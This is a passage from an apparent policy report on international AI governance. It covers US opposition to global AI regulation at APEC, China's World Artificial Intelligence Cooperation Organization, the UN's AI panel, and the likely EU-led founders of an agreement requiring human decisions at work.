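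The American government opposes anything broader. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before. The United States is more willing to sign agreements that protect its own technology. On 15 November it joined nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, in a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

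In July 2026 China and 28 other countries, among them Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the organization's aims only in general terms, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Huang's plan uses the same name but goes much further, proposing a treaty body with binding standards. In 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, neither of which can bind states.

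An agreement requiring human decisions would therefore probably have to begin without the United States, and perhaps without China. EU governments are the most likely founders, because they already have to apply such a rule to platform work and would lose little by extending it to other workers. They could look for partners among the governments that voted for Convention No. 193 in June despite American opposition.
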